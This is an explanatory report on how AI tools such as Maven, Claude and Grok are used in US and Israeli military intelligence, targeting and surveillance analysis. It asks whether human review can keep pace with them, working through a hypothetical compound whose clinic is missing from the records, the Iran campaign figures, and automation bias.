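# Military AI in intelligence and surveillance analysis, and whether human review can keep pace

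## How intelligence becomes a target, and where AI enters

Military intelligence means gathering information about an adversary and making it usable for a commander, and targeting means choosing what to attack and how. The two overlap heavily because almost everything a commander knows about a proposed target comes from intelligence staff. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in both. Image-recognition software marks vehicles and buildings in satellite pictures, and large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots, summarise reports and answer questions about them. A person still formally decides whether to strike, but it is less clear how much that person can check, since software may already have chosen and worded much of what they read.

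The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual that all American forces share, gives a detailed public account of how targeting should run. It is doctrine, so it describes what staffs should do and is not evidence of what any particular staff did. It also predates the military use of LLMs. Some of the more detailed rules are not public. Defense Daily describes the later version of the American instruction on protected sites as classified, and ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the manual on targets that appear during operations, has restricted distribution. Outsiders therefore work from older texts, and details may have changed.

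### From a satellite image to a database record

A hypothetical compound outside a town has a wall, a long shed, a fuel tank, six trucks and, beside the gate, a small building with its own door onto the road. An army supply unit uses the shed. The small building was a guardhouse until two years ago, when the district turned it into a clinic.

Intelligence work on the compound starts with collection, the gathering of raw material. A satellite photographs the site, an aircraft picks up radio traffic nearby, and an informant mentions rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that demand for sensors has generally outpaced supply, so somebody has already chosen this compound over some other place. In processing, technicians and software turn the satellite's signal into a picture with coordinates and a time on it, and intercepted speech into a translated transcript. People then work out what the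 material means, which is analysis, and write it up and send it to whoever needs it, which is reporting.

An imagery analyst can count the trucks beside a shed and measure the building, but it is harder to tell what the shed is for. The Joint Chiefs distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as shape and location, from its functional ones, meaning what it does and how, and they warn that function is often difficult to discern. The trucks could belong to an army depot or a grain merchant, and a new door visible in the picture is not enough to identify a clinic. Another analyst therefore compares the picture with the intercept and the informant's account, and reaches a judgement with some doubt left in it. For example, the analyst may conclude that the shed is probably a supply depot and note that a single source has reported rockets there, without confirmation.

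The judgement then goes into a target database, the official record of what a site is and does. In the 2018 manual this is the Modernized Integrated Database. Each site has an identification number, coordinates and a category code for its function. The codes for protected sites appear in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), where 43420 means a medical clinic. The database continuously copies its contents between hundreds of nodes. When a planner opens a target's electronic folder, software assembles it on the spot from database records and stored images. This lets everyone work from the same information, but that includes any mistakes in it. If the compound's only entry is "supply depot", from before the clinic opened, planners in every headquarters will see that outdated entry.

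The same database feeds the no-strike list, one of the main protections against hitting the clinic. The list names places and things that forces should not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. Sites are usually listed for legal reasons, but they can also be listed as a matter of policy, according to a national reservation that NATO (2016) published with its targeting doctrine. An attack on a listed site therefore does not always break the law. A site can also lose its protection, for instance if the enemy stores weapons in a school.

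Staff can begin a no-strike list by querying the database for certain category codes, but a query for clinics finds only the sites that somebody has coded as clinics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff foresaw places like the invented compound and require staff to give a protected building inside a military installation its own record and code. Staff must assume that the building serves a protected function unless they confirm otherwise. Commands may list unverified sites to keep them safe while someone checks. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for wrong coordinates, duplicate identities and wrong codes, and commands compare the no-strike list with the target lists to find contradictions. All of these checks work on existing entries, so somebody has to notice any protected building that has none.

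### Who checks what

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders consider for possible action. Before an attack, a command nominates a site for development as a target. Staff open a folder, fill it with evidence and, once the folder meets a set standard, add the site to a list of candidates. If the commander sees a high risk that staff have misjudged the site, or that it also serves civilians, intelligence agencies can vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases. The commander does not have to act on an agency's doubts.

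A board then validates the candidate target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how forces may fight. A valid target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. For each operational period, commands nominate targets from those lists, staff rank them, and the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list.

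Five kinds of reviewer matter most along the way.

| Reviewer | What they check | The question at the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | What the site does and how good the evidence is | Who reported the rockets, and when? |
| Imagery specialist | What the pictures show, where exactly, and what has changed | Did the small building always have a door onto the road? |
| Targeteer, the specialist who builds the case for a strike | Whether the strike serves the objective; aimpoint, weapon and likely damage nearby | Would a smaller weapon spare the building at the gate? |
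| Military lawyer | Compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement | Does anything on the site have protection? |
| Commander | Whether the military advantage justifies the risk | Strike, change the plan, or leave it? |

Before a strike, commands should make sure that the imagery behind the damage estimate is no more than 90 days old. A commander can extend that to 180 days if intelligence gives no sign of change among the civilian objects nearby. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that the rule implies no refresh standard for the intelligence database, so a recent picture of a building can accompany an old description of what the building is.

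Target folders are long, so targeteers condense them into briefs, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan instead of reading the folders. This was the doctrine before LLMs arrived. A commander who approves a long list of targets relies on short descriptions, on the understanding that subordinates have read the full folders.

### Weeks or minutes

The time available for all this depends on how the target arose. Staff know about planned targets in advance and can keep them in a database for weeks or years. Other targets appear, or come within reach, during operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call handling these targets "dynamic targeting" and say it usually happens within the current 24-hour period. It has six steps, which soldiers often call the kill chain.

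Suppose a rocket launcher drives into the compound's yard at noon. A drone operator or a piece of software finds it in the video. Staff then fix it by pointing more sensors at the yard, confirming what the object is and establishing exactly where it stands. They track it by keeping a sensor on it, and if they lose it they generally have to fix it again. In the fourth step, called "target", staff validate the launcher, check it against the no-strike list and other restrictions, estimate the likely damage, choose a weapon and get approval. A crew then engages it, and analysts assess the result. NATO's version adds a step called "exploit". A single aircraft with a camera and a weapon can sometimes carry out the whole sequence. For a planned target, the same steps mostly confirm decisions staff have already made.

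The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standard of rigour to planned and dynamic targets, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. The launcher may leave in twenty minutes, and the lawyer gets only the time that the other steps leave over. With planned targets, the risk is that the review is out of date. The compound may have had a thorough review three years ago, a year before the clinic opened. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, but someone has to check the target again for that to become apparent.

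A large enough campaign can also reduce the time available for each planned target. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral now at a Washington research institute, estimated in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that American forces were processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the 2026 operation against Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, so the average is not the review time per target, and no published records back his estimate. Still, the volume shows why commanders want software to do some of the reading.

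### What the software does

Image recognition software labels parts of a picture. Developers give it many example images in which people have marked objects such as trucks and launchers, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its labels match the human ones closely enough. On a new picture, it draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.92" or "launcher, 0.41". Someone has to set the minimum score for a box to appear on the analyst's screen. A threshold of 0.5 would hide the possible launcher, while 0.3 would show it along with many things that are not launchers. The score measures how well the pixels match a visual category. It does not measure the probability that a truck belongs to an army, or indicate what the building next to it is for.

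An LLM generates text one token (a short word or a fragment of one) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. It can then summarise, translate and answer questions, often very well. The basic method does not include checking a finished sentence against its source, although developers can add that step.

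This matters for intelligence reports because much of their value lies in the hedging. Suppose the file on the compound contains the sentence "One informant of unknown reliability said in March that the shed may contain rockets." A summary that reads "The shed contains rockets" is shorter and easier to brief, but it omits the single source, the unknown reliability, the date and the word "may". A tired human could write the same bad summary, but software can produce thousands in a day, all in the same confident prose.

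An LLM's training does not include last night's classified reports, so developers usually add retrieval. Software cuts the stored documents into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives the LLM the top few along with the question. The LLM then generates an answer from that text, ideally with references that a reader can open. A new report becomes usable as soon as the software has indexed it, with no retraining.

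Retrieval also has a cutoff. For example, 400 reports might mention the compound, but the system passes only the ten highest-ranked passages to the LLM. If an analyst asks about military activity at the site, a two-line note that a "health post" has opened by the gate matches the question poorly and might rank fourteenth. The LLM would never receive the note, so its answer could accurately reflect all ten passages and still leave out the clinic.

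### In the loop, on the loop

Tools like these form a decision support system when they inform or recommend a decision that a person formally makes. Such systems differ from weapons that select and attack targets themselves, which are the subject of much of the public argument about military AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were already describing targeting automation as decision support in 2018. They urged commanders to automate steps where possible but warned against relying on automation for targeting expertise. They gave the example of weather data, which a machine can pass straight to a user who doesn't know whether a forecaster has looked at it, so a risky decision may rest on expired information. The same worry applies to a summary of a compound, which a user may also receive without knowing whether anyone has checked it.

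With a human "in the loop", a system cannot act until a person approves; with a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Montgomery told CBS News that a human was "still in the loop" in the Iran campaign, which may well be true under the first definition. But that definition requires only that a person approve, whether the reviewer has ten seconds and a one-line summary or a day and the whole folder. Human review in a fuller sense needs time, information and the authority to say no.

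The loop that soldiers invoke most often comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. Boyd described conflict as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using experience and prior knowledge to make sense of what one has observed. Each action changes the situation and restarts the cycle. Militaries seek speed because a side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent responding to circumstances that have already passed.

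The little public evidence suggests that AI mostly enters in the first half of Boyd's cycle. A source with direct knowledge told CBS News that Claude, Anthropic's LLM, was mainly used to sift and summarise large amounts of intelligence reports, and that targeting remained human-driven. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson likewise says the gain is in the "find and fix" steps. One unnamed source and one journalist's account are thin evidence. If they are right, human-driven targeting is still less reassuring than it sounds, because orientation is central to Boyd's cycle and shapes what people decide and even what they look for next.

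### Where the clinic can disappear

Before anyone has formed a view of the compound, image-recognition software can determine which of several thousand pictures an analyst opens. If its developers trained it on trucks and launchers, it draws boxes around those but not around the small building by the gate. Machine translation can turn "medicine store" in an intercepted call about a delivery into "supply store", which fits the theory that the compound is a depot.

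During analysis, retrieval can omit the health-post note and a summary can remove the doubt from the rocket report. A query of the target database then selects sites by category code, which returns the compound under its old code. The sites are then ranked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each one fitted the operation's objectives. Before the 2026 attack on Iran, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for this work, did much of that in several minutes. The account rests on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. They also placed Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review, so the later reviewers start from what it displays.

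A draft list can contain more targets than forces can strike, so staff draw a cut line across the ranking. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, forces will most likely engage the targets above it. A score that lifts the compound above the line moves it from a file that someone may eventually check into the next day's plan.

The brief comes last, and an LLM could draft it from the folder: "Supply depot, probable rocket storage, no listed protected sites." Each phrase has a source, but the lawyer may have forty more briefs to read. Manson told GZERO Media about an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little information about why the machine had flagged them. This is one anecdote, but it fits what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.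 A reviewer can still catch the error by opening the original photograph or the informant's report, if the system links to them and the strike is not due in the next few minutes.

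## What official records show about US systems

In May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress a detailed account of military AI in the Iran war in his *Written Statement for the Record*. He credits the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform with enabling American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". He also argues for more investment. He names no LLM and gives no error rate, and other official records have similar gaps. Contract notices, service messages and court papers show how big the programme is and what its managers claim for it. The public depends mostly on journalists and their unnamed sources to learn what the software did on a particular day.

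### From drone video to a shared screen

Project Maven began in 2017 with drone video. At the time, Stanley writes, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching the footage for small anomalies, and engineers believed that image-recognition software could sift it and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Palantir then took over the work.

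According to Stanley, the detection software worked but helped little on its own, because analysts still had to move between eight unconnected screens and a stack of PowerPoint slides. The Maven team therefore sent engineers to sit with military units and build software around how those units made decisions. Over time, the detection tool became a workspace where intelligence staff, planners and commanders look at the same data.

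The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies and studies satellite imagery, took over the imagery side of Maven in 2022, as Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir’s AI software in major expansion* reports. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the NGA to hand Maven over to Stanley's office, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Feinberg also wanted to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it a protected line in the multi-year defence budget.

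Maven has grown quickly. In June 2024 the Pentagon announced it would extend the system to thousands of users under a contract worth up to $480 million, according to Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* (2024). By May 2025 it had more than 20,000 active users and a contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Stanley put the number above 50,000 users a year later. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) links to a September report of more than 100,000.

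Daily use is hard to infer from these totals. A contract ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may order, which can be far more than it spends, and a count of users may include people who open Maven once a month. The Marine Corps gave a narrower figure of some 5,500 Marines who used the system in the month before a training summit in August 2026, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Marines also now file situation reports through a Maven application instead of manually, so some of the reports that Maven's users read originate in Maven.

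In 2024, Maven drew on existing intelligence databases, satellite imagery and public material such as social media posts. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cited earlier official statements that it had more than 150 data sources, and two months later Manson told GZERO Media that it had more than 179. Stanley adds that his teams connected new sources of intercepted signals during the war. Adding sources does not by itself correct an outdated entry in the target database, which Maven displays with its other data.

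Terrill also reports that officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people eight hours. "Process" could mean anything from indexing a page for later searches to having an LLM summarise it, and the total may count the same report many times. Either way, most of those pages probably reach a person only if software selects them.

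### What Palantir's demonstrations show

Palantir has demonstrated parts of the software in public. Tom's Hardware reports that yellow boxes on the map mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A feature called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes which weapons platform and munitions to assign to each target. The outlines around no-strike zones would help a tired reviewer, but they can only be as complete as the no-strike list they are based on.

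Other demonstrations use large language models. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarises Wired's account of one. The software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks the chatbot what unit it might be, and its output suggests an armoured battalion, based on the pattern of equipment. The analyst can then send a reconnaissance drone for more pictures. When the analyst requests "courses of action", the chatbot lists an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, which the analyst can pass to a commander for approval. After the commander chooses, the software plots routes and assigns equipment to jam the enemy's radios. In a separate demonstration from 2025, Claude generated an intelligence report on a Ukrainian drone operation.

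These are sales demonstrations, so they show that the functions exist but little about how well they work or how often soldiers use them. They do show where a check could go, because the guess about the battalion comes early and everything after it depends on it. Sending the drone gives the analyst new evidence, but an analyst who skips that step and asks for courses of action gets three ways to attack something nobody has confirmed.

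Stanley praised the speed of this sequence at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports him saying that commanders had once consulted eight or nine systems and could now go from identifying a target to acting on it in one. A single system is more convenient, but it may remove an accidental check. When a lawyer and a targeteer used separate systems, a discrepancy between the systems might have revealed an outdated record.

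Tom's Hardware attributes to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as NGA director, a statement that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. In May 2025, however, Today Headline quoted Whitworth describing what sounds like the same number as a goal. Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The number needs particular care because the rate at which a machine can propose targets is very different from the rate at which staff can correctly judge them.

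### How classified reports become a one-page brief

There is no detailed public manual for summarising classified reports with an LLM, but the likely steps can be inferred from the rules on networks, Maven's published features and how retrieval systems usually work. In this example, an analyst wants a one-page summary about the hypothetical compound.

The analyst has to start on an approved network. American forces keep unclassified, Secret and Top Secret material on separate networks. An LLM on the public internet cannot lawfully access the classified ones, so a copy of the model must run on servers inside the network. In June 2026 government lawyers counted only three models that could support critical operations on both Secret and Top Secret networks, Gizmodo reported. Until October 2026 the Marine Corps could use Maven only on the Secret network, and an unnamed source told Vincent that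 the new licence covers all three levels. The network also limits what the model can summarize, so if the intercepted call about the compound is Top Secret, an analyst on the Secret network will get a summary that omits it.

Permissions narrow the search further. The Marine Corps gives its people accounts only on networks they are authorized to use. A well-built system also checks permissions for each file before retrieval, so the LLM never receives a passage that the user isn't allowed to see. Two analysts can therefore ask the same question and get different summaries, and neither will know that the summaries differ unless the software displays a warning.

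The system next retrieves the passages that best match the question and gives them to the LLM with instructions, for example to fill one page, date every claim and include each source's reliability. The LLM then writes a draft, ideally with a link from each sentence to its source. A link guarantees only that the passage exists, so someone still has to open it to check whether the draft has left out a qualifier such as "may".

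The analyst then edits the draft, which is the main human review in the sequence. Comparing the draft's sentences with their sources is fairly quick when the links work. Finding what the draft lacks is slower, because it has no link to a missing note about a health post. The analyst would have to search again with other words, such as "nurse" or "medicine", and would need a reason to think the search was worth the time. The analyst also has to mark the page's classification, since facts from several reports can be more sensitive together than apart.

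Finally, a supervisor releases the page and it goes up the chain of command. Press reporting offers some support for this step. A source who had seen a Palantir demonstration told the BBC that officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report.

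Releasing a machine-drafted page can also mislead the next analyst. Once the page is in the document store, later searches can retrieve it. If it mentions rockets in the shed, the next draft may cite both the page and the informant's original report, making one unconfirmed rumour look like two sources. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It long predates LLMs, but faster drafting gives it more chances to happen. Staff can prevent it by labelling machine-drafted pages and excluding them from later searches. Officials have not explained whether Maven works this way.

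### Claude, its replacements and GenAI.mil

According to the BBC's report, Claude was the first advanced LLM used in government agencies doing classified work, and officials had used it there since 2024. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Palantir's software for intelligence and defence agencies would include Claude. Its early jobs on Maven were identifying possible targets, tracking logistics and summarising intelligence from the field, according to a summary of the Washington Post's reporting in Mail.ru's *WP*. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

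The arrangement broke down over the limits Anthropic put on military use. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran the next day, while Claude was still installed.

Accounts differ on when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had ceased using Anthropic's products, and repeated this to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, in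 intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Some of them described Claude as embedded in Maven but did not make clear whether the last uses were there. Michael may have been right about Maven while Claude remained in use elsewhere, or the removal may have been less complete than he thought.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are now on Maven. Michael said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he did not compare their accuracy. A comparison would be useful because an analyst who has learned which mistakes one model tends to make cannot assume that its replacement makes the same ones, even though the display may look the same.

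GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot portal on unclassified systems, had over 1.2 million users in May 2026 by Stanley's count, more than twenty times his figure for Maven. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the portal offered Google's Gemini before adding models from OpenAI and xAI. People presumably use it mostly for office work, but Stanley mentions that some of its agents, chatbots set up for a particular task, give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", and he is pleased that such agents are replacing static manuals. An officer could therefore be relying on an LLM's account of both the intelligence and the law.

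Stanley also told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through the portal. An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents", and complained that work which took 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems. Both statements could be true if access varies between offices, or if Stanley's count includes very simple agents. Another official had told his team not to bring him any product they hadn't run through AI at least once, because he wanted them to learn the skill. An order like that raises usage figures whether or not the tool improves the work.

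### What the Iran figures count

Klare reports a White House count of 8 April that matches Stanley's "upwards of 13,000 targets". The count covers the first 38 days of the war and includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iranian industry. Earlier statements indicate the pace. Manson reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Terrill gives officials' figure of more than 2,000 in 96 hours, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a total of 5,500 by 11 March. The averages below are rough because all the totals are round numbers.

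| Period | Targets struck by the end | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (28 February) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 4 | 2,000 | about 330 |
| Days 5 to 12 | 5,500 | about 440 |
| Days 13 to 38 | 13,000 | about 290 |

Planners may have prepared much of the list before the war, which would explain the burst of strikes on the first day. If so, they had more time to review those targets than one would infer from the strike rate, though they may not have used it. It is also unclear what counts as one target, since the shed, fuel tank and yard of the hypothetical compound could be counted as one or three.

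These numbers are counts of what American forces hit, which depends on aircraft, missiles and crews as well as software. The claim that Maven "enabled" the strikes could mean that they would have been impossible without it, or only that staff used it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. If so, by this crude comparison, American forces managed about half as much fourteen years before Project Maven existed. Software may well explain part of the difference, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

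Katrina Manson's best-known figures describe Maven's capacity. Manson, a journalist who has studied the programme closely, told GZERO Media that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had LLMs and 5,000 a day with them. No official record confirms these numbers. Over the 38 days, American forces struck about 340 targets a day, so if Maven ran at 5,000, the great majority of what it processed did not become a strike that day. Staff might have rejected those candidates, saved them for later or found that they were duplicates. "Process" might also mean much less than proposing an attack.

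The time per review would depend on the number of reviewers, which is not public. At 5,000 targets a day, 100 people working 12-hour shifts could spend about 14 minutes on each target, and ten people could spend less than a minute and a half.

Stanley's claims about time are harder still to interpret. He writes that Maven and its companion platform compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". On the next page, he says the time needed to "synchronize targeting" in Central Command's region fell "from weeks to hours". These can't be the same measurement, because going from days to seconds is a speedup of thousands of times, while going from weeks to hours is closer to a hundredfold.

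The second claim is easier to understand. To synchronise targeting, staffs have to agree who will strike what, when and with which weapon, and much of the delay comes from waiting for other headquarters. A common screen could plausibly cut that from weeks to hours. "Seconds" fits a search or a sort, and Cooper used the same word in March to describe how AI tools sift data. But Stanley doesn't define where his "targeting timeline" starts or ends. If it ran from the first detection to a commander's approval, seconds would leave no time to read a target folder. He probably didn't mean that, but a member of Congress couldn't tell from the statement.

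Whitworth gave another measure in 2025, when he said that one unit in an exercise had gone from sensing a target to engaging it in minutes instead of hours. Each of these claims could be accurate for a different part of the work, but none shows how much of the time saved came from faster machines and how much came from giving people less time to check.

### What Claude and Grok did

The Washington Post published the boldest account of Claude's role. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that, as the war approached, Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance, in the version relayed by Anews, a Turkish outlet. The Decoder, a technology site, renders the same passage with the softer word "suggested". The Wall Street Journal also included "target identification" among Claude's tasks, according to Olson (2026),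 in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Captain Timothy Hawkins, Central Command's spokesperson, gave Manson a similar account on the record. He said that AI did the initial screening of data and produced "points of interest", and that the tools did not make targeting decisions. He declined to name the tools.

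Defense One went further and argued that Claude was an add-on, a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other parts. It pointed out that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any LLM. This is a good argument that Maven could run without Claude, but a weaker one about what Claude did once staff had it. The later BBC report suggests that Claude was more than an interface, since its sources said that data from Maven went into Claude and other LLMs for tasks such as identifying potential military targets.

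Part of the dispute is about terminology. In American doctrine, a site becomes a valid target only after people have checked and approved it, so software doesn't "create" targets in that sense, however many it proposes. A spokesperson could call a dot on a screen a "point of interest" while an engineer calls the same dot a "possible target".

The public evidence makes it likely that Claude helped to assemble and rank candidate targets, but it does not show whether analysts had already vetted them. The phrase "generated hundreds of possible targets" fits either case. If a planner asks for all radar stations near the coast, Claude might turn the request into a database query and list sites that analysts vetted months earlier. Its main possible errors would then be leaving sites out, misranking them or passing on old entries. Claude might instead read several hundred intercepts and propose a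 building that no analyst had considered. A misread sentence could then put a new place on the list, and the reviewer would need to examine the evidence from the beginning.

In a sworn court statement in June 2026, Stanley described a government version of xAI's Grok running within Maven. He also repeated the figure of 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The statement was for a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had brought against xAI over the gas turbines at one of its data centres. The Justice Department opposed the lawsuit, arguing that the military needed the company's AI.

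News outlets disagree about whether Stanley said Maven or Grok enabled the strikes. In Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report, he says Maven "enabled" them. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, and Common Dreams both report the same sentence with Grok as the subject. According to Fields, the sentence ends by calling the result a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible, so Stanley gave Grok some credit whichever system he named as the subject.

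The functions he lists for Grok are more modest and include planning support, writing and combining reports, forecasting supply needs and managing personnel. Stanley did call xAI's data centre vital to missions that include targeting, but the public record does not establish that Grok selected any target or authorised any strike, as Daitzman notes in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*.

Michael's remarks in September are hard to reconcile with Stanley's sworn statement. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" at the time of its dispute with Anthropic, which came to a head the day before the war. If that is accurate, Grok can hardly have contributed much in the first 96 hours. But Manson's sources described Claude as one "among" several LLMs on Maven that week, so Grok may have been installed but little used. Both men had reasons to describe the models'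 importance as they did, since Michael wanted to justify switching suppliers and Stanley's statement was meant to help keep a supplier's power on.

### What officials have not published

Stanley writes that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster than any analyst alone and "often more accurately". He cites no test and gives no rates of false or missed detections, and no count of summaries that analysts had to correct. He tells the subcommittee, "The question now is not whether it works," and then discusses extending these tools to over three million users. His statement does not mention civilian harm, although the press had by then reported a preliminary military finding that an American missile had hit a school on the first day.

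The number of rejected nominations is also missing. If reviewers at a headquarters saw 1,000 nominations and rejected 300, human review had at least some effect. If they rejected three, the nominations may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have been approving them without checking. Review times would help distinguish these two explanations, but they have to be recorded for each task. An average of ten minutes could combine an hour on one difficult site with a few seconds on each of the others.

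Some of this should be easy to collect. Software of this kind can record when a user opens a folder, whether the user follows the link to the original report, and when the user approves. In a message that Vincent quotes, the Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, so if such logs exist, the Pentagon should be able to get them. The logs would not show whether a decision was correct. To check that, someone would have to review the full folders again for a random sample of approved targets, with no deadline. Even if a sample of 300 contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level, which for a campaign of this size would be about 130 targets.

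## What investigative reporting shows about surveillance analysis

The Pentagon has published no such sample, so most public evidence about how reviewers behave comes from people who did the work and later talked to journalists. The fullest accounts concern Israel, whose officers have described software that translates Palestinians' phone calls and software that marks people as suspected militants. They gave details that official statements leave out, including how long a check took. But most spoke anonymously, so readers can't verify their jobs or their reasons for talking.

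### From a phone call to a suspect

Surveillance analysis turns recordings and other traces into claims such as "this man works for the army". Suppose an army intercepts calls in the town near the hypothetical compound. One caller is a driver who delivers medicine to the clinic by the gate and has nothing to do with the depot.

Speech recognition software turns the driver's calls into text, and a second model translates the text into the analysts' language. Dialect, slang and bad lines cause mistakes, and even a perfect transcript loses his tone of voice. If he says "I'll kill him" about a colleague who is late again, the software may get every word right. A keyword search for threats will then find the sentence, but the transcript won't include the laughter that followed.

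The software also has to identify the caller. It may have a phone number, a handset's serial number, an address, and a name spelled differently in three databases. It can link these records to the wrong person when two men share a name or when the driver uses his cousin's old phone. Such a mistake can do more damage than a bad translation because it puts the cousin's records from last year in the driver's file.

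Analysts can then map the driver's contacts, drawing each person as a point and each call as a line. The driver calls the depot's guards every week to have the gate opened, so the map shows him in regular contact with soldiers. Call records contain the time and length of a call but not the reason for it. The map also grows quickly. If everyone has 100 contacts, up to about 10,000 people are within two steps of any suspect.

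Location records add a person's daily routine, which analysts call a pattern of life. The driver's phone arrives at the compound at seven every Tuesday, stays for forty minutes and is at the same house every night. A soldier's phone might follow much the same pattern. A phone mast gives only a rough location, which could cover both the clinic and the shed, and the record tracks the phone even when somebody else carries it.

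Finally, a model can give the driver a score. Developers might start with files on people the army already considers militants. Training finds features those files have in common, such as frequent calls to soldiers or a recent change of phone. Someone with many of these features gets a high score, and staff choose the score above which a person goes on a list. If the original files include cooks and clerks who never fought, the model will tend to flag other cooks and clerks.

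Even a good model can produce a poor list when the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose 20,000 people in a population of a million adults belong to an armed group. If the software flags 90% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, its list will contain 18,000 members and 9,800 other people. The list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct, is about 65%, even though the software was right about 99% of the non-members.

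Errors also accumulate across steps. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 77% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a later step sometimes exposes an earlier error, for example when one man's phone seems to be in two cities at once. But someone who sees only the final score cannot tell which step might be wrong without going back to the recording, which may be in a language they don't speak.

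### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200, the part of Israeli military intelligence that intercepts communications, already uses software for several of these steps. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the unit has small language models that sort material, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. The March 2025 article was a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

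These tools let commanders in the West Bank read raw intercepts without knowing Arabic or waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. This saves time, but it can also cut out the linguist who would have recognised a joke. Two sources said the models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis, two very different things. Another source described a model that searches for words indicating "troublemaking".

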